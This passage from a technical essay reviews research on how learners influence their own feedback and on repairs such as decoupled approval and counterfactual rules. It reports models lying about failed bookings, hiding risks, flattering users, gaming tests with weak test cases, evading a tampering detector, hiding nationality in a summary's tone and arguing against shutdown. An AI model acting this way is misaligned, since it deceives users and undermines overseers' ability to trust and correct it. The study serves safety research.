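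In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the other response did. To check whether this was a quirk of GPT-4.1, the researchers asked 20 people to pick the best and worst responses to about 1,000 prompts. Their choices gave figures of 36.05% and 1.31%.

The raters did not favor the habit itself. When GPT-4.1 compared otherwise similar responses, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the response with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. It had learned the opposite of its rater's preference, even though the rater's choices were honest and sensible.

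The raters mostly saw quality and "AI" together, so it was impossible to tell from their choices which of the two they wanted. The insurer in the fraud example could not separate its two weights for the same reason. Good answers without "AI" would have helped separate quality from "AI", but the model rarely wrote one.

The researchers then optimised against these preferences in three ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the reward model's score in small steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the system writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without further training.

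| Method | Responses that mention "AI" before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |

Quality, as GPT-4.1 judged it, rose along with the habit. Anyone watching only the quality scores would have thought that training was going well.

The PPO runs used a β of 0.001. On matched pairs, the average reward gap in favour of "AI" was about 0.6, so at the optimum the formula would multiply the odds on "AI" by roughly 10²⁶⁵. With such a weak penalty, the initial model had almost no direct influence on the result. It still influenced the evidence, and that influence pushed the habit far above its initial rate of 19.4%. A stronger penalty would have kept the trained model closer to the initial one, preserving both its faults and its merits.

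### Separating the causes

Hahm and colleagues also varied how strongly quality correlated with the habit in the starting model. They trained a new reward model for each version and used best-of-N sampling.

| Link between quality and "AI" | Only the preferred response has "AI" | Only the rejected response has "AI" | Responses with "AI", from N = 1 to N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% to 60% |
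| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | no increase |

A slight advantage in quality was enough for the habit to triple. With no advantage it did not spread, so repetition in the training data alone does not explain the result. The trigger phrase does not explain it either, because the habit also rose from 45.4% of responses to 97.2% in a version of the model that behaved the same way on all prompts.

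Using a reward model that has never seen the biased comparisons may not stop a habit from spreading. Four independent reward models all usually preferred the version without "AI" in matched pairs, but the use of "AI" still spread under best-of-N sampling. Skywork-Reward, one of the four, gave responses with "AI" an average score of −6.3 and those without it −37.4, because the responses with "AI" were better.

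These reward models had not learned anything false. They picked the best of the responses the language model generated, and would probably have scored a good answer without "AI" higher if there had been one. The reward model trained on the biased comparisons would often have rejected even that answer. Using an independent reward model therefore removes the learned error, but the language model still generates a narrow range of responses.

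A model's false prior can also pass to other models through shared data. Hahm and colleagues took two smaller language models that did not link quality with "AI" and trained them with PPO on reward models built from the biased comparisons. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, much smaller increases than the original model's. In a separate test with best-of-N sampling, linking quality with "AI" in 5% of the comparisons was enough to produce the effect.

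None of the mitigations stopped the habit without lowering quality. The table shows three reward models that other researchers designed to resist misleading patterns, each used with PPO. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins against the initial model, with ties counting as half.

| Reward model | Highest share of responses with "AI" | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
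| InfoRM, which discards information irrelevant to the preferences | 59% | 64% |
| RRM, which adds mismatched responses to the data | 67% | 70% |
| WARM, which averages several reward models | 100% | above 90% |

The researchers also repeated the process, each time adding comparisons between the best trained model's responses. By the fifth round, both responses mentioned "AI" in 64.52% of pairs, up from 3.12%. The word could not explain the raters' choice in those pairs, so it carried less weight in the reward model. The habit then spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly.

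The study's main limit is that the researchers deliberately built in the link between quality and the habit, so it shows that ordinary RLHF can amplify such a habit but not how often this happens. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect arises in standard training. They cite a finding that reward models trained to prefer truthful answers can show a political leaning, which suggests that such links can form without anyone planning them. The same process also spread nine other built-in biases, including promotion of brands, sexist propaganda and a tendency to argue against being switched off, so a link that formed naturally could have more serious effects than the overuse of one word.

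### Learning what makes users approve

In that experiment, the model affected only which responses the raters saw. A model trained on ratings from its own users can also affect how they rate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In four settings, they repeatedly trained safety-tuned models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

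In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, the user was considering something harmful. The simulated user enjoyed doing it and then rated the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. In both settings, the model changed the ratings it received by influencing what users believed or did. In the other two, which involved therapy-style conversations and politics, it mostly gave users the agreement they were already inclined to reward. The model had not altered those ratings, though they were poor evidence of what was good for the users.

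Even when only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. The trained model scored no differently from the initial model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even at three quarters of the total. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

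Language models played the users in that study, so it shows what a model can learn from such ratings but not how often real people give them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart emoji from users, as about 0.1% did. They then compared three versions of a chat model, trained with no weight, some weight or more weight on this prediction alongside helpfulness and safety. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

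| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% increase is uncertain, since the paper's 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The interval assumes the prompts are independent, but one user may have sent many of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model was bringing about the moment when people give hearts, while asking less about what they wanted. Some of the extra hearts may reflect real enjoyment, since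 the responses also became more cheerful, but the experiment can't separate those from hearts prompted by goodbyes.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users often rated the model's final answer but not the clarifying questions that came before it. Reward models trained on these ratings came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Such a reward model discourages questions that could correct a wrong guess about the user. After an attempt to train directly on user signals failed, the developers used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

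A model can also influence what users ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model could raise its average score without improving on any prompt, by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or discouraging hard ones. This would look like an improvement in an ordinary trial that compares the ratings of two models. A judge can detect it by also comparing the models on a fixed set of prompts. But a change in what users ask isn't always a fault, because people may need time to discover what a better model can do.

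### Training again on users the model has influenced

The studies so far train on ratings from people whose tastes stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when users' tastes drift towards the model's outputs and the developer keeps retraining on what they choose. In each round the model's probability for output x becomes

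(1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · p(x) · H(x)

where p(x) is its present probability and p_ref is a fixed set of reference data. The share of training data that comes from users' choices among the model's own outputs is η. H(x) is above 1 for outputs that users choose more often than average and below 1 for the rest. Users' tastes then move a little towards the new model's average output.

If all the data come from users' choices (η = 1), the system can end with the model producing only one kind of output and users preferring exactly that kind. This can happen with any kind of output. Wei and colleagues prove that the system converges to such an end point if the model and the users both start close enough to it. Feedback would then keep confirming a preference that the model had helped to create, as with the music assistant.

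With enough reference data, the system reaches the same end point from any start. However, the proof applies only when users' choices supply a tiny share of the data, at most about one part in ten billion at the main experiment's settings. The experiment used 10% and the outputs still stayed balanced, so the proven limit is far stricter than necessary there.

The main experiment used an image model and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate when users preferred those instead. This is weaker evidence of a self-confirming prior than it may seem, because tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. After 20 rounds, the users' original preference still had a weight of about 82%, so the model mostly amplified what users already wanted. The researchers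 also ran the process on news texts with GPT-2, a small language model, and again varied the users' initial preferences but not the initial model.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) considers language models that train on a mixture of real text and earlier models' output, without users choosing between outputs. It concludes that a fairly small amount of real data stabilises training. In the simplest case, each round uses 5% real text and 95% output from the previous model. The initial model's share of the result is then 0.95ᵗ after t rounds, or about 8% after 50. With no real text, it stays at 100%. For a value learner, the real data would have to come from people the model had not influenced. Otherwise, the initial model could still affect the result through them.

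### Whether different starting models end in the same place

Only an experiment that varies the starting model can show whether the initial model's effect persists.

| Study | How the model influences its evidence | Comparison of starting models |
|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | Chooses the queries, by writing the responses that raters compare | Three strengths of the link between quality and the habit, under best-of-N sampling only |
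| Williams and colleagues | Changes the answers, in two of the four settings | Llama-3 and several sizes of Gemma-2 |
| Han and colleagues | Changes the answers, by bringing about the goodbyes that attract hearts | None; one initial model with three reward weights |
| Wei and colleagues | Changes the answers by changing users' tastes, and chooses the options | None in the experiments, which vary users' initial tastes |

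The findings from *CharacterFlywheel* are about changed answers, and those from *When Both Sides Adapt* are about chosen queries. Neither set of findings relies on comparing starting models.

The two studies that varied the starting model suggest different conclusions. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the starting model determined what the reward model learned, even though the raters used the same standard throughout. But the experiment used best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the difference would last through many rounds of training.

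In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the Llama and Gemma models all became more harmful, despite their earlier safety training. The good behaviour that developers had put into the initial models washed out, and the users' ratings determined how the models ended up behaving. A prior washing out is therefore not reassuring when the feedback rewards the wrong things.

As far as the experiments show, none of these models deliberately steered its learning rule. But RLHF can still be riggable, because the same rater's choices favoured "AI" when one model wrote the responses and slightly disfavoured it when another did.

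To find out how a particular system's initial model affects the outcome, a judge could take two initial models and train each one twice, once on comparisons of its own responses and once on comparisons of the other's, keeping the raters, prompts and penalty the same. If the models differ after training on comparisons of their own responses but agree after training on the same set, the difference arose because the initial models produced different evidence. If they still differ after training on the same set, the cause is the penalty, the range of responses each model tends to write, or training that stopped too early. Training both models on only one set would hide any difference caused by the evidence, just as replaying one log hid the effect of framing.

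A test that needs only one model takes less work. The judge writes pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, then compares the reward model's preferences with those of fresh raters. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the reward model favoured "AI" in 77% of such pairs and GPT-4.1 in at most 21%. But the judge has to guess which features to test, and the four independent reward models would have passed. So the judge must also check the language model's own responses to see whether it ever writes a good answer without the feature. If the model has information about its users, the judge should examine its responses to different kinds of user separately, because an average would hide harm to 2% of them.

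## Choosing a repair

A repair works only on the failure it was designed for. If a learner has stopped asking about something, making it ask again will help. But if the way it frames its questions determines the answers, extra questions will only make it more certain of whatever it already favoured. A judge therefore has to identify the failure before choosing a repair. Each repair also depends on an assumption, and that assumption is usually how the prior can still affect the result.

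### Getting the missing questions asked

Thompson sampling, described earlier, is an easy remedy to add to an existing learner. The learner draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. In the assistant example, the assistant knows that task A earns approval half the time. It gives a 30% probability to task B earning approval 80% of the time, and a 70% probability to B earning it 30% of the time. When it maximised immediate reward, it did A every day. With Thompson sampling, it starts by doing B on about 30% of days.

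In this example, that is enough for the prior to wash out. If 0.8 is the truth, the evidence can't drive the assistant's probability for 0.8 to zero, so the assistant keeps returning to B. Every result from B is informative, so the assistant becomes certain of the truth in the long run. If 0.3 is the truth, the assistant does B less and less often.

Thompson sampling also helps the seller who was stuck at a price of 1, where both demand models predict the same sales. The seller draws one of the models and charges the best price under it, either 0.78 or 1.33. The models' predictions differ by 13 percentage points at the lower price and 20 at the higher one, so every customer provides evidence. Early on, this can lose more revenue than staying at 1. If the first model is true, charging 1.33 loses about half the possible revenue, while staying at 1 loses 8%.

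The method only picks options that are best under at least one hypothesis. This often rules out asking the person a direct question, because asking earns no approval by itself. The prior still determines how long the learner waits before trying an option it considers unlikely to be best.

A minimum query frequency deals with both problems by making the learner ask certain questions on a schedule, whatever it believes. Suppose the assistant has to do B once every 20 days, and otherwise does it only when its probability for 0.8 is above the 40% threshold. If 0.8 is the truth, the two methods compare as follows:

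| Starting probability for 0.8 | Average wait for the first try of B with Thompson sampling | Average time for scheduled tries to bring the assistant above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 days | about 110 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | about 260 days |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 days | about 520 days |

If the prior gives the truth probability p, the first wait under Thompson sampling grows in proportion to 1/p. Under a schedule, the delay grows only with log(1/p), because each try multiplies the odds. A schedule therefore protects better against a very bad prior.

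If B really earns approval only 30% of the time, each scheduled try loses 0.2 approvals on average, and the losses continue indefinitely. Over 1,000 days the assistant loses 10 of the 500 approvals it could have earned. A designer could reduce this loss by spacing the tries out, for example to days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That schedule loses only 2 approvals in the first 1,000 days, and the number of tries still grows without bound, as the earlier convergence results for bandits require. But an assistant starting at 0.1% needs about 13 tries, which would then take more than 4,000 days.

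The designer should also set the schedule's minimum for questions on which the competing hypotheses predict different answers. A quota of customers at a price of 1 would not have helped the seller.

Someone other than the learner can also choose the questions. This comes closest to restoring the conditions of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because learners with different priors then face the same questions. In the lunch example, the two assistants could disagree forever if each chose its own questions. If both instead saw the same record of 20 orders from the new café, the 30% assistant would become almost certain of variety, and the 70% assistant would also reach odds of about 21 billion to 1.

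An outsider who chooses the learner's questions doesn't know what the learner is unsure about, so many of the questions will be wasted. The outsider's own assumptions also determine which questions go unasked. And if the outsider chooses questions based on information about the person that isn't in the record, the choice is itself evidence that the usual update leaves out.

### When exploring could do lasting harm

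All three remedies make the learner, or someone else, try things that currently look bad. This does little harm with lunch orders, but some mistakes are permanent. The assistant in the earlier example gives 91% probability to the hypothesis that a person would withdraw all trust if it ever raised the subject of money. With Thompson sampling, it draws some other hypothesis 9% of the time and may then raise the subject; a schedule would force it to. Doing so lets the assistant escape a dogmatic prior if the pessimistic hypothesis is false, but if it is true, the assistant permanently loses the person's trust and can make little use of what it has learned.

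No exploration rule can tell these cases apart in advance, because the evidence that would distinguish them comes only from taking the action. A designer who adds exploration overrides the learner's caution and has to judge independently which mistakes people could recover from.

One repair is to let a trusted person explore while the learner watches. For example, a human adviser might decide when to bring up money, and the learner would see how the conversation went. The learner can then find out how well the adviser's choices turn out without taking any unfamiliar action itself, but it learns nothing this way about options the adviser never tries.

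The reply also depends on the adviser's results applying to the learner. If the pessimistic hypothesis is that the person would resent the subject only when the *assistant* raises it, a good conversation with a human adviser is no evidence against it. And if the adviser brings up money only when the person seems relaxed, a learner that can't also see the person's mood will conclude that the subject is safer than it is.

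A learner can also ask about an action instead of trying it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a procedure in which an agent describes each proposed action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent acts. The agent could also hold back if the score is too low. The learner gets the supervisor's forecast instead of an experimental result, so it is only as well informed as the supervisor. Uesato and colleagues consider the procedure impractical because a person would have to approve every step, but they build their repair for changed answers on it.

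### Feedback from people the learner can't reach

The most direct way to stop a learner from changing people's answers is to train it only on answers it had no chance to change. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a version of this in 2017, which they called a counterfactual oracle. As Uesato and colleagues describe it, the system trains only on outputs that the supervisor never sees.

For the assistant that frames its questions, a designer could set aside a random 5% of questions and have someone else ask them in neutral wording, out of the assistant's sight. The assistant would learn only from those answers. Its framing of the other 95% could no longer affect what it learns, whether it frames questions out of habit or because it benefits from it.

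This repair leaves 95% of the feedback unused, and designers will be tempted to mix it back in. In the example, mixing it back in would undo the repair. Suppose the person values B and the assistant leans towards A. Each framed answer raises the surplus of "A" answers by 0.6 on average, and each neutral answer lowers it by 0.6, so 95 framed answers and 5 neutral ones produce an average surplus of 54 "A" answers. An assistant that treats both kinds alike will reach the wrong conclusion unless more than half of the answers are neutral.

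The repair assumes that the learner's influence ends with each question. If the assistant has spent a month playing jazz for someone, hiding it for one evening won't bring back their earlier taste. The answers then have to come from people the assistant has never served, whose preferences may differ from those of the people it serves.

### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval lets the learner act on the same people who judge it. At each step, the learner carries out one action drawn from its policy and independently draws a second action, the query, from the same policy. The supervisor rates how good the query would be in the present situation, and the learner updates its policy using only that rating. An action that inflates ratings therefore inflates the rating of whichever query was drawn, not its own in particular.

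Suppose an assistant can either describe the options neutrally or flatter its supervisor. The supervisor would truthfully rate the neutral description 6 and the flattery 4, but flattery puts the supervisor in a good mood, which adds 5 to the next rating. The assistant currently flatters the supervisor half the time.

| Action under judgement | Average rating if the supervisor judges the action just taken | Average rating if the query is independent |
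|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 6 | 8.5 |
| Flattery | 9 | 6.5 |

In the ordinary set-up, flattery gets the higher rating. With an independent query, flattery inflates both ratings by 2.5 on average, so the true gap of 2 between them remains.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this works for what they call additive, query-independent corruption. Write δ(s, k) for the supervisor's true approval of query k in situation s, π(k | s) for the probability that the policy picks k, and c for the amount that the action just taken adds to the rating. A policy-gradient learner changes its policy in proportion to the rating times ∇ log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. Since c doesn't depend on k, the average change is

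E[(δ + c) · ∇ log π] = E[δ · ∇ log π] + E[c] · E[∇ log π]

The last factor is zero, because a policy can make some actions more likely only by making others less likely. The average update is therefore the same as if nobody had tampered with the rating. In a setting small enough to list every situation and action, a version based on Q-learning provably converges to the actions the supervisor most approves of.

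Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on c is strict. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings only of queries about themselves. Suppose flattery makes the supervisor think better of flattery alone. If the assistant flatters a share q of the time, the average rating is 4 + 5q for flattery and stays at 6 for neutral descriptions. An assistant that starts out flattering less than 40% of the time will learn to stop, but one that starts above 40% will learn to flatter always. The starting policy now acts as a self-confirming prior. This fits their suggestion that a weaker guarantee may hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

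Framing a question to favor A breaks the condition in the same way, because it improves people's opinion of A but not of B. Decoupled approval therefore offers no guarantee for a learner that frames its questions this way, though it does for a learner that puts people in a generous mood.

This repair also has a practical drawback, because supervisors have to judge actions that nobody took and imagine results they won't see. The theory assumes that supervisors know the environment well enough for their approval to reflect an action's long-term effects.

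### How the method has fared in tests

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor recorded the agent's feedback, so the agent could raise its recorded feedback by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

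| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
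| Trained on true rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval, which the agents maximised one step at a time. These agents had no reason to look for the blocks, but tampered if they came across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it lowered the rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering.

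Another common repair is to train the agent against a tampering detector, but the agent can learn to evade it. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent kept for testing. But the agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

This experiment is mainly of historical interest and gives little evidence about present systems. A trained network replaced the human supervisor and gave accurate approval. Each result averages only two training runs, and training took about 100 million steps. The experiment showed that the algorithm could work with neural networks, but not that people could supply the approval it needs.

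Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later tested a related method on language models in *MONA*. They trained agents to maximise only the reward for their current step, which included an overseer's judgement of how useful the step would be later. The overseer judges the action the agent actually takes, not a separately drawn query, so this is not decoupled approval. The method instead removes any gain from using one step to set up a better rating for a later one.

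In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code, which the researchers scored using the model's own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The one-step method, using the same feedback, led to lower measured reward but better code.

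Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how easily a designer can lose the benefit. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the summary. Nationality was a useful predictor in the data. In a variant that they compare to decoupled approval, they scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking how well that decision turned out. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy acted on it. Feedback on a summary therefore has to be an overseer's opinion of it, formed without looking at its results.

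This limits the learner to strategies whose merits the overseer can see. The method also doesn't help when a single step is enough to win a better rating, as when a chatbot agrees with whatever the user believes. The agent still has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. For value learners, the method would suit an assistant that might reshape someone's taste over weeks to earn approval later, but not one that words a single question to steer the answer. It also wouldn't stop the music assistant, which changed people's tastes without aiming to. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and meant it for much more capable ones.

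### Making the target a fact

A learner with a steerable rule needs a different repair, because honest answers don't help if it can choose which ones to adopt. The repair is to make its reward function depend on something it can't change. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

The first is the direct learning described earlier, which treats feedback only as evidence about the person's intended reward function. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that the user wants diamonds, and collects them. The causal-path argument implies that a direct learner's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

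This guarantee depends on the prior over reward functions and the observation model, both of which the designer has to supply. A mistake in either can make the learner ignore corrections. Suppose the learner is 95% sure that a person wants thorough reports, and the person says "brief" five times. If such statements are 80% reliable under its observation model, its confidence in "thorough" falls to about 2%. If they are 55% reliable under the model, its confidence falls only to about 87%, and the learner keeps writing thorough reports.

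The other way is to aim at a counterfactual reward function. The designer picks a fixed policy that should have little influence on people, which Everitt and colleagues call π_safe. The learner maximises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed π_safe. In the grid world, π_safe might be to walk to the user and stay there. A learner that has seen how the user makes corrections can work out that the user would have set the reward to favour diamonds. It therefore collects diamonds and gains nothing from changing its actual reward function.

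Everitt and colleagues see an advantage over direct learning because the designer no longer has to specify how a person's values produce their answers. The learner can watch people and estimate how they set reward functions, provided that this process is learnable, stable, and the same whether or not π_safe is followed. However, the learner may ignore a correction that people would not have made under π_safe, such as a complaint about a problem that its own behaviour revealed and π_safe would never have caused. Both approaches can also take a lot of computation.

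### Armstrong's counterfactual construction

Armstrong and colleagues show that the same idea can make any learning rule uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an envelope that contains a reward function. There are three instructions that a designer might give:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago. The past is fixed, so the learner can't influence this.
- Maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour. This is highly riggable, since the learner can write its own.
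- Maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the learner on. The learner can still write its own message, but that reveals nothing about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

To turn this into a formula, take any learning rule ρ, however riggable, and a default policy π. For each environment μ, define

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

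The first factor is the probability that following π in μ would produce the complete history h. The second is the probability that the old rule gives to reward function R after that history. The sum is therefore the result that the old rule would have given, on average, if the learner had followed π. It depends on the environment and on π, but not on what the learner actually does. The learner then estimates it by the usual Bayesian average over environments:

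P(R | h, ρ_π) = Σ_μ P(R | η_π, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

Here ρ_π is the new rule and ξ is the learner's prior over environments. In the career example, if the default policy is "ask the mother", the child's target becomes whatever the mother would say, even if the child only talks to the father.

The child gives an 80% chance to the parents agreeing, 15% to only the mother saying "banker" and 5% to only the father saying it. Under the old rule, the child gained 0.9 points by asking the mother. Under the new rule, if the father says "doctor", the child gives a 27% chance that the mother would say "banker". If he says "banker", that chance is 89%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average is 55%, the same as if the child asked the mother, so the child can't shift the expected conclusion by choosing which parent to ask.

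The choice of default policy π matters because the construction removes the learner's influence but keeps any fault in that policy. With "ask the father" as the default, the new rule would be just as uninfluenceable, but it would give the opposite career whenever the parents disagree. If the default policy frames its questions towards A, the learner will aim at what people say in response to that framing.

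### The prior about what people would have said

The main difficulty is the last factor of the second formula. Nobody observes what people would have said if the learner had acted differently, so the learner has to infer it from its model of the environment, which starts from a prior. The learner therefore depends on a prior over what people would have said instead of a prior over what they want.

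Suppose the father says "doctor", and the child has to infer what the mother would have said.

| What the child believed about the parents beforehand | Probability that the mother would have said "banker" |
|---|---|
| They always agree | 0% |
| They agree 80% of the time, with the uneven split above | 27% |
| They answer independently, with even odds | 50% |
| They always disagree | 100% |

All four children have the same evidence and an uninfluenceable rule. None of these figures would change even if the father repeated his answer every day for a year. The rule gives the learner a fixed fact to learn, but not the evidence needed to wash out its prior about that fact.

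The learner can collect such evidence by following the default policy some of the time. If the parents in 20% of families disagree, asking both parents in 100 randomly chosen families would estimate that rate to within about eight percentage points. Priors about how often parents disagree would then wash out as the number of families grew. A child who has heard only from the father would still have to rely on the overall rate, and would be wrong about some mothers.

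This solution is harder to apply to the envelope. Once the learner has been turned on, its designers can't also observe the same hour with it off. They can only compare it with learners left switched off in places they assume are similar. That assumption becomes weaker the longer the learner runs, because the world with it resembles the world without it less and less.

For a learner that changes people's values, a default policy of doing nothing means aiming for the values people would have had without it. The learner then cannot gain by changing people's values, but this target has faults, such as holding people to ambitions they would have been better off losing.

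### The algebraic correction

Armstrong and colleagues also give a repair that needs no hypothetical answers. A designer can make a rule unriggable by working out how far each action would shift the rule's expected result, then adding a correction to the reward function to cancel the shift.

Start with the expected result under a default policy. After history h and action a, the correction is

T(ha) = (expected result before the action) − Σₒ P(o | ha, ξ) · (expected result after observation o)

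The designer adds T to whatever reward function the old rule produces, and repeats this at each step.

In their example, action a makes R the reward function whatever happens. Action a′ leads to one of two equally likely observations, of which one gives R and the other gives R′. If a is the default, the expected result before acting is R. After a′, the old rule would give ½R + ½R′ on average, so the correction is R − ½R − ½R′, or ½R − ½R′. The new results are:

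| What happens after a′ | Old rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| The observation supports R | R | 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ |
| The observation supports R′ | R′ | 1/2 R + 1/2 R′ |

These average to R, as the condition requires, but the first is odd to learn. Suppose R gives 1 for a report that arrives on time, and R′ gives 1 for one that is accurate. If a person says that punctuality is what counts, the assistant would score a punctual, accurate report at 1 and a punctual, inaccurate one at 1.5. It would then have a reason to add mistakes, which neither R nor R′ gives it. If the person says instead that accuracy counts, the assistant would still give punctuality as much weight as accuracy.

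The correction makes the learning rule unriggable, so the learner's best policy never gives up reward with certainty. But the learner may end up with a reward function nobody proposed.

This repair also depends on the prior, through the forecast P(o | ha, ξ). If the observation supporting R follows a′ 80% of the time instead of the forecast 50%, the corrected results average to 1.3R − 0.3R′, so someone who knew the true odds could still steer the rule.

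### Rules that people can change later

These repairs require the designer to settle the learning rule in advance. Designers rarely get such things right the first time, so they will want to change the rule during the run. Armstrong and colleagues concede that changing it almost certainly makes it riggable, because the learner could influence the people who modify it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that the learner judge future outcomes by its current learning process, and plan as though that process will never change and will guide all its later actions. The learner then has no reason to cause or prevent a change to the process, and people can still replace it if it starts to cause trouble.

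Such a learner doesn't prepare for changes it could have foreseen, and may have to undo its own work. In the grid world, it could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after a correction. It also won't protect its learning process from accidents. The guarantee assumes that the learning process affects the world only through the learner's own actions. If people can see what the learner has concluded and treat it differently as a result, it may have a reason to change its conclusions.

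### Matching repairs to failures

None of these repairs helps if the learner's prior gives the truth zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues say that a learner has a "grain of truth" if its hypotheses include the truth, and they treat meeting this condition as a central problem even for idealised agents. The last column of the table assumes that the learner meets it.

| Failure | Sign | Repair | Cost | What still depends on the prior |
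|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner stops asking | Counts of informative questions stop growing | Thompson sampling | Worse results early on, and a risk of lasting harm | The wait before it tries something it thinks unlikely to be best |
| | | Minimum query frequency | A small loss that never ends, and the same risk | The number of tries it needs |
| | | Someone else chooses the questions | Many wasted questions | Which questions occur to that person |
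| Finding out could do permanent harm | Some hypotheses predict a loss that nobody could undo | A trusted person explores | That person's time, and no evidence on what they avoid | Whether their results count as evidence about the learner's own actions |
| The learner changes the answers | Answers follow randomly assigned framings | Feedback from people it can't reach | Most other feedback goes unused | Little, once there are enough informative answers |
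| | | Decoupled approval | Supervisors must judge actions that nobody took | The starting policy, if actions can raise their own ratings |
| The learner steers its learning rule | The expected conclusion differs between actions | Direct learning | The designer must specify the observation model, and the learner may ignore corrections | The observation model, and the prior over values where evidence is thin |
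| | | Counterfactual reward function or rule | Heavy computation, and some real corrections don't count | Beliefs about what people would have said |
| | | Algebraic correction | Reward functions that nobody proposed | Forecasts of each answer |
| The learner changes people's values | People it serves differently come to want different things | Aim at the values they would have had without it | Gives up on improving those values | Beliefs about how they would have developed |
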